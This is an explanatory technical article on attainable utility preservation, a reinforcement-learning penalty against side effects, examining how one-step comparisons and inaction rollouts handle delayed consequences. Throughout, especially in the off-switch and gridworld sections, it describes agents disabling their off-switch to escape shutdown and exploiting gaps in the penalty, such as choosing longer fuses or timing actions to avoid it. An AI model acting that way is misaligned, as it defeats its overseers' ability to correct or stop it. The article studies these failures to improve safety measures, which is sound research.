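# Delayed consequences and the horizon of attainable utility penalties

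## How the penalty works and where a horizon enters it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method meant to keep the agent from causing side effects that nobody thought to forbid. At every step, it subtracts a penalty that grows with how much the latest action changed the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) motivates the method with a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function did not account for the equipment. Correcting the reward function afterwards does not repair the damage.

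Many side effects take time to appear. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), by the researcher Victoria Krakovna under the screen name Vika, gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, when the agent's penalty is calculated, the vase is in the air and still intact, so a penalty that compared only present states would not penalize the drop. By the time the vase hits the pavement, the agent has taken several more actions, and the vase would break anyway. AUP compares estimates of future value, so it has a chance of penalizing the drop when it happens. That chance depends on how much of the future the estimates cover.

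### States, actions and Q-values

Researchers usually model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state s (such as where the agent and the vase are, and whether the vase is whole), and the agent takes an action a. A transition rule, which may involve randomness, then gives the next state, and a reward function R(s, a) gives a numerical reward.

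The agent maximizes a discounted sum of these numbers. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The agent is short-sighted when γ is near 0 and gives distant rewards almost full weight when γ is near 1. Discounting also keeps the sums finite when a task has no end, as the introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ), or about 33 when γ is 0.97.

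A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It measures what the agent could achieve, which may be very different from what the agent will do.

The no-op, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Doing nothing is a natural baseline for a cleaning robot but a poor one for a car, because, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a program that stops steering on a highway will probably crash.

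### The AUP reward

Most penalties of this kind have the same skeleton, which Lindner and colleagues set out in their review. The agent receives its task reward minus λ times some measure of how far the actual situation deviates from a baseline, the situation chosen for comparison. AUP measures the deviation in Q-values. In the form given by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent trains on

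R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / |𝓡|) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the primary reward, which the designers wrote for the task. The auxiliary set 𝓡 is a finite set of other reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on, used only to compute the penalty, and |𝓡| is their number. Each Qᵢ is the Q-function for Rᵢ. Each term of the sum compares how much of one auxiliary reward the agent could still collect after action a with how much it could collect after idling for a step. Dividing by |𝓡| gives the average change, and λ, which is zero or more, sets how heavily that average counts against the primary reward.

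In an invented example, γ is 0.97, λ is 0.1, and there are two auxiliary rewards. The first gives 1 for every step that begins with a certain vase whole. The second gives 1 for every step that begins with the agent on a charging dock three moves away. If the agent smashes the vase immediately, the first Q-value is 1, compared with about 33.3 if it idles. The second Q-value is the same in both cases because smashing and idling each take one step. The average change is about 16.2, so the penalty is about 1.6. If the agent instead walks one step towards the dock, the second Q-value is 30.4 rather than 29.5, and the penalty is less than 0.05. A task reward of 1 would be many times larger than the penalty for the walk but smaller than the penalty for smashing the vase.

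Turner and colleagues proved a general bound that explains this gap. Suppose the agent can with certainty get from one state to another within k steps, and back again within k steps. Then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For neighbouring states (k = 1) the bound is 1, so the penalty stays small for changes the agent can easily undo. If there is no way back, the bound doesn't apply, and the difference can approach 1/(1 − γ).

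In the 2019 version of the method, Turner and colleagues instead divided the summed differences by the total Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty became a fraction of everything an idle agent could still attain. This makes the penalty insensitive to the units of the auxiliary rewards. It also makes λ easier to interpret. An action that ends the episode makes every auxiliary goal unattainable and incurs a penalty of exactly λ, so an agent that earns 1 for finishing its task will never finish once λ exceeds 1. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designers' belief about how far R might be misspecified.

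Because the penalty uses the absolute value of each difference, it applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justified penalizing gains with the example of shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so hiding from the designers raises its auxiliary Q-values compared with idling. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. In their small test worlds, the variant that penalized only decreases disabled the off-switch, while the full method, with predictions several steps ahead, did not.

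AUP also discourages welcome changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a costless way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job; a penalty on all impact would push it to leave the air as it was. Some later work, such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), penalizes only losses, again measured with random auxiliary rewards against a no-op. Tong, Lu and colleagues built a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a drowning child. Their penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5% when an empty vat stood on the agent's shortest path. But it also cut the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3% when a person was trapped inside the vat, and rescues came back only when they added a separate reward for the other's welfare.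 Exempting gains in the agent's own abilities from the penalty evidently does little for people whose welfare those abilities don't reflect.

### Why random goals might stand in for the right one

The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything the designers want. In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. The idea depends on different goals sharing the same means. Spilled paint hinders every objective that needs a clean floor, and going hiking delays arrival at the airport, whatever the reason for the trip. If the optimal values of most reward functions rise and fall together in this way, an agent that keeps its attainable value steady for arbitrary goals will probably also keep it steady for the goal its designers intended but failed to specify.

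That is a conjecture about environments, and the support for it is experimental. If the values were uncorrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random reward functions before finding one that meant "don't have side effects". Five were enough in a gridworld where the danger was permanently pushing a crate into a corner. A single auxiliary reward was enough to reduce side effects in SafeLife, a much larger test suite based on Conway's Game of Life. The correlation depends on the agent's own abilities, though, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect. For example, AUP would barely penalize breaking a vase that could never matter to anything the agent might do.

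Assigning each state a random number as its auxiliary reward is practical only when there are few states. The early gridworlds had dozens, but SafeLife has billions, so there Turner and colleagues computed the auxiliary reward from the output of a learned encoder network, which compresses the agent's observations into very few numbers (by default, one).

### The three baselines

Penalties in the literature compare the agent's situation with one of three baselines. The starting state baseline is the state of the world when the episode began. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized for everything that has changed since then, even the movement of a clock's hands, which gives it a reason to interfere with processes unrelated to its task.

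The initial inaction baseline is the situation that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. The agent is no longer penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a clock ticking, but it is penalized for its own successes. For example, a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. The robot can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own earlier effect to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

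The stepwise inaction baseline is the situation that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent is then penalized for each transition only once, when it is rewarded for that transition, which removes the incentive for offsetting. The AUP formula uses this baseline because Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) both start from the current state s, whatever the agent did to get there.

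### Three things called a horizon

A version of AUP without Q-values is a useful baseline for how far ahead the penalty reaches. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses AUP as one of five utility terms for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. The single-step form of that term compares the expected auxiliary utility of the states just before and just after an action, and assumes that a no-op would leave the world unchanged. If the auxiliary utility registers only whether the vase is whole, dropping the vase incurs no penalty, because it is still whole in the next state. Reaching beyond the next state requires something other than this comparison, and "horizon" can refer to three different limits on that reach.

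One horizon is the length of an inaction rollout, a predicted sequence of states in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. The formula above doesn't use rollouts, but a designer can run one from the state after the action and another from the state after a no-op, then compare values further along, when the vase has had time to land. The designer must then choose how far to run them. Turner and colleagues stopped at time step 9, in episodes of at most 20 steps. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists choosing a long enough window among the approach's open problems. A rollout predicts no states past its end, though a Q-value taken at the last state may still reflect later consequences.

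Discounting sets a softer limit. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps over which discounted rewards still matter, and the usual rule of thumb estimates it as 1/(1−γ). A γ of 0.99 gives 100 steps, the example in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026). The two main AUP papers used a γ of 0.996 in the gridworlds and 0.97 in SafeLife, which gives horizons of 250 and about 33 steps. Similar values of γ can therefore give very different horizons, which is why *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) converts γ to 1/(1−γ) before fitting a model to it.

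Discounting reduces a reward's weight gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. With γ at 0.97, the horizon is about 33 steps, and a reward that far away still has about 37% of its weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses a stricter definition, the delay beyond which only half of the total weight remains, which gives a horizon of about 23 steps for the same γ. Both horizons are measured in steps, so the physical time they cover depends on how long a step lasts. In one set-up, the engine study spaced its control actions ten time units apart and used a γ of 0.9, so ten steps covered a hundred units of physical time.

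The remaining limit comes from training. Outside tiny worlds nobody has the true Q-values, so a program estimates them, and the estimates are slow to reflect late consequences. The standard update moves Q(s, a) towards R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Suppose a vase takes five steps to fall and the initial estimates don't account for crashes. The first crash corrects the estimate for the last step before impact, and further updates carry the correction back, one step at a time, to the drop. One gradient step carries credit back by at most one transition, according to *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026). Target networks, which are copies of the value network refreshed only occasionally, can slow the process further, as *Mitigating Value Hallucination in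 Dyna Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2020) explains. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues trained the auxiliary Q-network for a million steps and then froze it, so the penalty left out any late consequence that the estimates did not yet reflect.

A designer can't simply extend all of these limits at once. Raising γ lengthens the effective horizon, but it also increases the number of actions that could be credited with each outcome, which makes the values harder to learn. Even perfect Q-values with γ close to 1 could miss some delayed effects, because they assume that the agent acts skilfully from the next step on. If the agent could bring about the same late effect just as well one step later, comparing the action with a single no-op would show almost no difference.

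## Why comparing an action with one idle step misses delayed effects

Comparing an action with a single no-op gives some serious delayed effects almost no penalty, even though the penalty is built from Q-values, which look ahead. If lighting a fuse now destroys a vase later, the value of lighting the fuse should include that loss. The problem comes from an assumption in the no-op's value about the steps that follow it.

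The assumption is easy to see in an earlier definition of Turner's. The forum post *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation* considers an agent with a model of its world and a rule for grading whole histories, meaning everything the agent does and observes up to some final step. To value an action, one averages over what the agent might observe next, takes the maximum over what it might do next, and repeats these two steps until the end. There is no discounting, so an effect that appears only at the final step counts in full. Turner noticed only months later how similar this definition was to ordinary discounted Q-values.

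Both definitions take a maximum over later actions, so the Q-value of a no-op describes an agent that stays idle for one step and then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can, rather than one that remains idle.

### The off-switch

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps. The only auxiliary reward, R_on, is 1 in every state except the shutdown state. Disabling the switch at the first step has a value of 1/(1−γ), and waiting has a value of γ/(1−γ), so the penalty before any weighting is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with having already shut down, which has a value of 0, would give a penalty of 1/(1−γ), or 250 at their γ of 0.996. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the example with the same two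 values.

The value for waiting looks slightly too low. An agent that waits at the first step is still on, so it still collects 1 for that step. The best policy for R_on then disables the switch at the second step, and the agent never shuts down:

Q(s₁, ∅) = 1 + γ · 1/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ)

That is also the value of disabling the switch immediately, so the penalty is 0. The published values would fit a different reward function, which gives 1 on each arrival in a state where the switch no longer works, because waiting would then lose the first reward. The correction strengthens the paper's point, because under the reward the paper defines, the agent receives no penalty for escaping shutdown.

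If the agent instead waits and disables the switch at the second step, the penalty is 249. Disabling is worth 250, while idling at that step leads to shutdown and is worth only 1, the reward for the current step. Disabling the switch at the first step has the same outcome but no penalty, so an agent whose task requires it to stay on has a reason to disable the switch early.

Turner and colleagues state the general problem in words: the one-step comparison penalizes an increase too little when the optimal auxiliary policies would themselves produce that increase at the next step. A short calculation shows how little. Suppose auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose an action a would be worth just as much to the auxiliary goal if the agent took it one step later. An idle agent can then take a at the next step, so

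Q(s, ∅) ≥ γ Q(s, a), and therefore Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) ≤ (1−γ) Q(s, a) ≤ 1.

The penalty counts at most one step's worth of any gain in ability, however large the gain. The 2019 version divides the penalty by everything an idle agent could attain, but this doesn't help, because the gain counted is then at most (1−γ)/γ of that total, or about 0.4% when γ is 0.996. With the default λ of 0.67, the penalty would reduce a reward of 1 for reaching the goal by less than 0.003. As expected with such a small penalty, the agent using the one-step comparison disabled the switch in the small test world that Turner and colleagues built around this example.

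This undercuts AUP's penalty on gains in ability, which was meant to discourage the agent from avoiding correction. With a one-step comparison, the penalty is substantial only for gains the agent must make immediately or lose. Shorter time steps weaken it further. If a designer halves the length of a step and raises γ to keep the same horizon in physical time, 1−γ roughly halves. So does the largest fraction of a gain that the penalty can count when the agent could equally well have made that gain one step later.

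### A fuse that the agent can or cannot put out

The off-switch example involves a gain, whereas this invented one involves a loss. An auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that begins with a certain vase whole. The vase breaks only if the agent lights a fuse, and then it breaks d steps later. An agent that leaves the fuse alone can get a discounted total of 1/(1−γ).

Suppose first that nobody can put out the fuse once it is burning. After lighting it, the agent collects 1 for each of d steps, counting the current one, and nothing after that. The total is (1−γᵈ)/(1−γ), so the penalty before weighting is

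1/(1−γ) − (1−γᵈ)/(1−γ) = γᵈ/(1−γ).

With d = 1, this is the ordinary penalty for smashing the vase. Each extra step of fuse multiplies the penalty by γ, but the agent still incurs it on the step when it lights the fuse, while the vase is whole. Delay alone therefore doesn't hide an effect from the one-step comparison. The same is true of a vase dropped from a tall building, as long as the agent can't catch it.

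Now suppose d is at least 2 and the agent can put out the fuse with a single action at any moment before it burns down, without reducing the auxiliary reward. The best policy for that reward puts out the fuse, and the vase stays whole forever. Lighting the fuse then has value 1/(1−γ), the same as idling, so the penalty is 0. This correctly measures what the agent could achieve, but the agent follows a policy for its primary task. If that task gives it no reason to put out the fuse, the vase breaks.

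The agent isn't penalized later either. Suppose it can put out the fuse from anywhere. At each later step, the action and the no-op both start with the fuse already burning. Until the last moment, the agent can still save the vase whether it walks on or stands still. At the last moment, the vase is lost either way. Because the two values match at every step, the agent destroys the vase without a penalty.

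A small change to the example brings the penalty back. Suppose the agent can put out the fuse only from inside the room, and it leaves through a door that locks behind it while several steps of fuse remain. Leaving ends its chance to save the vase, whereas idling for a step would have kept that chance open. The agent therefore incurs a large penalty for leaving the room, not for lighting the fuse.

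Putting out a fuse usually means giving up some auxiliary reward. For example, the agent might also earn auxiliary reward for standing on a charging dock, which it must leave to save the vase. The best auxiliary policy saves the vase only if losing it would forfeit more reward than saving it. If the agent can put out the fuse and return to where it would otherwise have been within k steps, the penalty cannot exceed k, however long the vase would have lasted. So until it burns down, a lit fuse within reach counts as an easily undone change, like a step across a room.

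The one-step comparison thus gives substantial weight to a delayed loss only if the action removes the agent's last chance to prevent it easily. It gives substantial weight to a delayed gain only if idling for one step would make the agent lose its chance to get the same gain later. The length of the delay matters much less than whether the agent can still change the outcome in the meantime. The calculation depends on what the agent could do for the auxiliary goal, even if its real task would never lead it to do so.

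Krakovna and colleagues describe a case much like the fuse the agent can put out. An agent places a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks when it reaches the end. As with the vase dropped from a building, comparing only present states misses the damage. Comparing attainable values instead catches it only if the agent cannot take the vase back off the belt. In their test world it can, because its task is to take a vase off the belt.

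Relative reachability, a penalty proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, has the same weakness as AUP. It penalizes the agent according to how much harder it has made each possible state to reach. Reachability is defined by the best policy for getting to a state, so the calculation again assumes that the agent will act skilfully as soon as the comparison is over. The undiscounted version counts only the probability of ever reaching the state. If the agent could still lift the vase off the belt in time, a state with the vase safely off the belt remains fully reachable, and comparing only the states one step later would show no loss of reachability.

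### Changing what the comparison assumes

A designer can avoid the problem for a particular danger by measuring a present fact instead of an attainable value. Nayebi does this for the off-switch, with an auxiliary utility intended to be 1 if the agent would shut down on a human's instruction and 0 if it would not. (Read literally, the definition counts every state that follows such an instruction as a shutdown state, which would make the utility 1 everywhere.) Disabling the switch should change the utility at the very next step, whatever the agent might do afterwards, so a one-step comparison is enough. But the designer has to think of the switch in advance, which AUP's arbitrary goals were meant to make unnecessary. Measuring a present fact also doesn't detect slow damage. If the agent started a leak that would corrode the switch's wiring over a hundred steps, the switch would still work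 at the next step, so the utility would not change.

In an online discussion of the gridworld experiments, one commenter suggested a more general approach, applying AUP to the auxiliary policies themselves. The original comparison is between disabling the switch and waiting, with the agent then achieving a random goal at any cost in both cases. Under the proposal, the agent would instead pursue that goal with low impact. If the auxiliary policy then left the switch alone, waiting would lead to shutdown, so disabling the switch at the first step would count as a large change.

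Whether this works depends on how heavily the auxiliary policy weighs its own penalty. Suppose that, in the off-switch example, R_on is the only auxiliary reward and the auxiliary policy subtracts λ times the one-step penalty from its reward. After one idle step, it has its last chance to disable the switch, which would bring 249 more reward than idling but incur a penalty of 249λ. If λ is above 1, the policy idles again and is shut down. Waiting at the first step is then worth only 1 + γ, about 2, so the real agent incurs a penalty of about 248λ for disabling the switch at the first step. If λ is below 1, the auxiliary policy disables the switch, and the two values cancel as before.

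Dividing by the value of idling, as in the 2019 version, doesn't change the threshold, because idling at the second step is worth exactly 1. In that version, the agent stops finishing its task once λ exceeds 1, so at least in this example, a designer would need to give the auxiliary policies a larger λ than the agent.

Turner replied that the idea had been intriguing since AUP first appeared and was probably worth testing, but worried that it would require more computation and reduce competitiveness. The computation grows because each auxiliary policy now needs its own penalty, which in turn depends on what low-impact policies could attain. The remedy in Turner and colleagues' planning agents leaves the auxiliary goals unchanged and compares the values at the end of inaction rollouts.

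## Inaction rollouts: predicting what follows if the agent stops

To penalize an action using inaction rollouts, a program predicts one future in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and another in which it does nothing throughout. The program then compares how much of each auxiliary reward the agent could still attain in the two futures.

The one-step comparison gave no penalty for lighting a fuse the agent could put out. A rollout predicts what happens if the agent lights the fuse and then does nothing. The fuse burns down, and the loss appears as a difference between this future and the one in which the agent never lit it.

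### Comparing values at one later step

Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent idles for one step, and Iⁿ(s) the state after n idle steps. Let s_a be the state right after action a, and let V(s) be the value of s for an auxiliary reward, meaning the highest Q-value available there. In a world without randomness, a rollout of n steps gives the action a penalty, for that auxiliary reward, of

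|V(Iⁿ⁻¹(s_a)) − V(Iⁿ(s))|

Both states lie n steps after s. If the auxiliary reward depends only on the state, setting n = 1 gives the one-step comparison again, apart from a factor of γ.

Turner and colleagues proposed this remedy in *Conservative Agency*, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* repeats it unchanged. In their off-switch example, two steps are enough. An agent that disables the switch and then idles is still on, so the value is 1/(1−γ), or 250, while an agent that idles twice has shut down, so the value is 0. The penalty before weighting is therefore 250, whereas they put the one-step penalty at 1.

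This version fails when the fuse burns for longer than the rollout. Suppose again that the vase breaks d steps after the agent lights the fuse, and that the agent could put out the fuse at any moment before then. If the rollout has at least d steps, the vase is broken at the end of one future and whole at the end of the other, so the penalty is 1/(1−γ), or about 33 when γ is 0.97. If the rollout is shorter, the fuse is still burning at the end and the best auxiliary policy would put it out, so the two values match and the penalty is 0. A ten-step rollout therefore gives the full penalty for a ten-step fuse and none for an eleven-step fuse, so an agent that can choose between them has a reason to pick the longer fuse.

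The cut-off applies only to effects that the agent could still prevent when the rollout ends. If nobody can put out the fuse, the value at the end already reflects the coming loss, and the penalty is γᵈ⁻ⁿ/(1−γ) for any d above n.

Armstrong and Turner disagreed about whether the difference in value at the end of a rollout should be discounted further. *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong's series of forum posts on ways around attainable utility penalties, considers a robot that can earn an auxiliary reward by standing on a red button. Armstrong worked out the one-step penalty for moving nearer to the button or further away, and said that a rollout of length l would multiply it by γˡ. Turner replied that a rollout compares the optimal value after the action and the idle steps with the optimal value after idling throughout, with no additional discount.

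The two calculations measure value from different moments. Armstrong's factor is right for calculating what the button is worth now to a robot that will idle for l steps before walking to it. Turner's version uses the values at the end of the rollout, as *Conservative Agency* also describes. If every rollout has the same length, the factor is the same for every action, and a designer can absorb it into λ. The factor is about 0.96 over nine steps with γ at 0.996, and about 0.37 over 33 steps with γ at 0.97. A designer who lengthened the rollouts and used Armstrong's version without adjusting λ would therefore weaken the penalty considerably.

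### Averaging over the whole idle future

Choosing an endpoint is unnecessary in the method of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, a paper they later renamed *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. The 2019 revision defines the rollout value of a state as a discounted average of the auxiliary value over all the states of an endless rollout:

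RV(s) = (1−γ) [V(s) + γV(I(s)) + γ²V(I²(s)) + …]

The weights add up to 1, so if the value stays constant along the rollout, the rollout value equals that constant. The penalty compares RV(s_a) with RV(I(s)). Effects count however late they appear, but later ones have less weight.

The series has a convenient recursive form. Everything after its first term is the same series started one step later and multiplied by γ, so

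RV(s) = (1−γ)V(s) + γRV(I(s))

A program can therefore store one number for each state and update it from the number stored for the next idle state, without simulating an endless future. The recursion printed in the paper has an extra factor of (1−γ) on the second term, which does not follow from the paper's own definition. With γ at 0.99 and a constant value of 100, the printed recursion gives a rollout value of about 1 instead of 100. It also reduces an effect's weight roughly a hundredfold with each further idle step, so a delay of even two steps makes the effect negligible.

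With the correct recursion, the fuse that the agent could put out is no longer free. Right after the agent lights it, d − 1 steps of fuse remain. Along the idle future, the value stays at 1/(1−γ) until the vase breaks and is 0 from then on. The rollout value is therefore γᵈ⁻¹/(1−γ) lower than if the agent had never lit the fuse. A Q-value is measured one step earlier, from the moment of lighting, and discounting by that one step gives a penalty of

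γᵈ/(1−γ)

The one-step comparison gives the same penalty for a fuse that nobody can put out. With γ at 0.97, the penalty is about 25 for a ten-step fuse and 1.6 for a hundred-step fuse.

A fuse that nobody can put out now incurs a larger penalty than before, because the auxiliary value falls as soon as the agent lights it. The terms sum to γᵈ(d − 1 + 1/(1−γ)). For a 34-step fuse, this is double the penalty for a fuse the agent could put out. That ordering seems reasonable, because the agent can still go back and save the vase only if the fuse can be put out.

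Unlike a comparison at a single step, averaging can miss an action's effects because early gains can cancel later losses. Suppose an action raises an auxiliary value by 5 in the first ten states of the rollout and lowers it by about 1.8 in all later ones. With γ at 0.97, the first ten states have 26% of the total weight, so the two rollout values are almost equal. In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong describes a stricter measure that takes the absolute difference at each step before averaging. It would give this action a penalty of about 2.6.

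Some gains in ability still incur almost no penalty under all of these versions. If a useful tool lies on a table and will stay there, the agent could pick it up just as easily after nine or nine hundred idle steps, so the one-step limit on the penalty still applies. A rollout adds a substantial penalty for a gain only if the opportunity disappears while the predicted agent is idle, as it does when shutdown is two steps away.

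### The five gridworlds

The main evidence that rollouts change behaviour comes from *Conservative Agency*. Turner and colleagues built five gridworlds, small maps of squares on which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. Each one tests for a particular side effect:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it.
- Damage: bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
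- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- Interference: stopping a pallet that is already moving towards a person.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, except in Offset, where it earns the reward for rescuing the vase. Episodes last at most 20 steps. The researchers also kept a performance score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts 2 for the side effect.

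The Model-free AUP agent learned by trial and error and used the one-step comparison. Most of the other agents had perfect models of their worlds and planned nine steps ahead. The AUP planners reused the auxiliary Q-values that Model-free AUP had learned for 30 random rewards, so their results differ because they compare values differently, not because some had better estimates.

| Agent | What the penalty compares | Correction | Other tests failed |
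|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Acting with idling from the current state, using rollouts | Passed | None |
| Model-free AUP | Acting with a single no-op | Failed | None |
| Decrease AUP | As for AUP, but counting only losses | Failed | None |
| Inaction AUP | The agent's situation with idling since the start | Passed | Offset |
| Starting state AUP | The agent's situation with the starting state | Failed | Interference |
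| Relative reachability | As for Inaction AUP, but counting only lost access to states | Failed | Offset |
| Standard | No penalty | Failed | Options, Damage |

A rough calculation shows how the full method passes Correction. With rollouts, disabling the switch changes nearly everything the agent could attain, so it incurs a penalty of about λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode and adds another penalty of about λ. At the default λ of 0.67, the two penalties together exceed the reward of 1, so the agent does better by allowing the shutdown. With the one-step comparison, only the second penalty is substantial, so the agent still does better by disabling the switch.

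Rollouts alone aren't enough, however. Decrease AUP also uses them, but it penalizes only losses, so it doesn't penalize the agent for staying on, which is a gain. Starting state AUP predicts idle steps after the action but compares the result with the value of the starting state. That value already reflects disabling the switch, because the best auxiliary policy would do so. An agent that disables the switch therefore appears to have changed nothing.

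Model-free AUP passed the other four tests without any rollouts, so the evidence for rollouts comes from Correction alone, where the delay is two steps. Turner and colleagues report that the results did not depend on the rollout length, as long as the rollout "allowed for relevant interaction with the environment". This is expected, because any rollout of two or more steps reaches the shutdown, and extending it adds no information. A 20-step episode can't include a side effect that takes 50 steps to appear, so this finding doesn't show how long rollouts should be when effects are slow.

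The paper also has the planners idle "until time step 9" when they compute a penalty. If that means step 9 of the plan rather than nine steps after each action, later actions have shorter rollouts. A three-step fuse lit at step 2 would burn down before the comparison, but one lit at step 7 would still be burning, so the agent could avoid the penalty by waiting to light it.

### The conveyor belts

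The first version of Krakovna and colleagues' paper, from 2018, had no rollouts. It used gridworlds to compare relative reachability with older penalties, such as one for making the starting state harder to return to. Relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline was the only penalty that produced the intended behaviour in every scenario.

The 2019 revision tested all three baselines, pairing the stepwise one with rollouts. It combined each baseline with several ways of measuring deviation, including attainable utility and relative reachability. Agents trained for 10,000 episodes with a γ of 0.99 for the penalty, and the researchers searched for the weight at which each penalty performed best.

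Two of the worlds have conveyor belts. In one, the sushi world, the belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, while the agent has an unrelated goal elsewhere. With the starting state baseline, attainable utility and relative reachability both made the agent take the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone and came close to the best possible performance.

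In the vase world, the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. With the initial inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent left the vase off the belt under every variant. In a third world, where the agent must push a box out of its way without trapping the box in a corner, attainable utility and relative reachability worked with all three baselines.

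These results suggest that adding rollouts to the stepwise baseline does not bring back interference or offsetting. They provide little evidence about delay, because the revision did not run the stepwise baseline without rollouts for comparison. The vase world would probably not have shown a difference between the two anyway. Rollouts add a large penalty for putting the vase back, since it would then break while the predicted agent idles, but with the stepwise baseline the agent has no reason to put it back.

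Krakovna and colleagues did not run the rollout value in the off-switch world, although it would have been a better test. Their implementation of the recursion assumes a deterministic world, in which each state has exactly one idle successor, and the off-switch world is not deterministic. They instead referred readers to Turner and colleagues' results, which use the comparison at a single later step. So neither set of experiments shows how the rollout value handles the problem that motivated rollouts.

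The two groups also got different results with the starting state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' runs, agents left the off-switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline, whereas in Turner and colleagues' runs, the Starting state AUP agent disabled it. The penalty weight, λ, may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default and noted that the Starting state AUP agent also leaves the switch alone when λ exceeds 1.

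### Predicting the idle future

AUP's one-step comparison needs only learned Q-values, but a rollout also needs a way to predict how the world will change while the agent does nothing. Both groups gave their agents perfect models of the environment, which is easy to do in a gridworld but almost never possible elsewhere.

In very small worlds, experience can replace the model. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recorded what happened when their agent took a no-op and used those outcomes to predict the inaction baseline. Where the agent had never tried a no-op, they assumed that the state would stay the same. The results were similar to those with an exact model. In a rollout, though, this assumption would be risky. If the agent has never stood idle beside a burning fuse, the rollout will predict that the fuse never burns down and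 the vase never breaks. To learn otherwise, the agent would have to try idling in the very situations where idling does damage.

Randomness makes the comparison even harder. The recursion is easy to extend by averaging the rollout value over the possible next states, but an average can hide what the agent did. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the others. They suggest comparing the agent's future with the one that would have followed under the same random events, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

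Longer rollouts also give small differences more time to grow. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, the state after almost any action soon differs greatly from the state after a no-op. The designer must then choose between a large λ, which discourages the agent from acting at all, and a small one, which permits real side effects. AUP is less prone to this problem than a method that compares states directly, because a change in the weather two towns away need not alter any auxiliary value. But where chance events do affect those values, a longer rollout increases the penalty for ordinary actions as well as harmful ones.

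### When doing nothing is a bad continuation

Even a perfect prediction of what follows inaction may be the wrong baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any point leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Rollouts can make this worse. After a single no-op, the auxiliary policy might grab the wheel in time, and a clean car would still be worth something. By the end of a long rollout, the car has crashed whether or not the agent spilled the coffee, so the spill makes little difference.

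Idling after the action causes the opposite error. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps. In the rollout it does nothing after leaving the ground, not even prepare to land, so the penalty reflects a fall that the real agent would have avoided. Any safe plan that would be dangerous to abandon partway through has this problem. A robot that lights a stove and intends to turn it off ten minutes later could receive the penalty for a kitchen fire.

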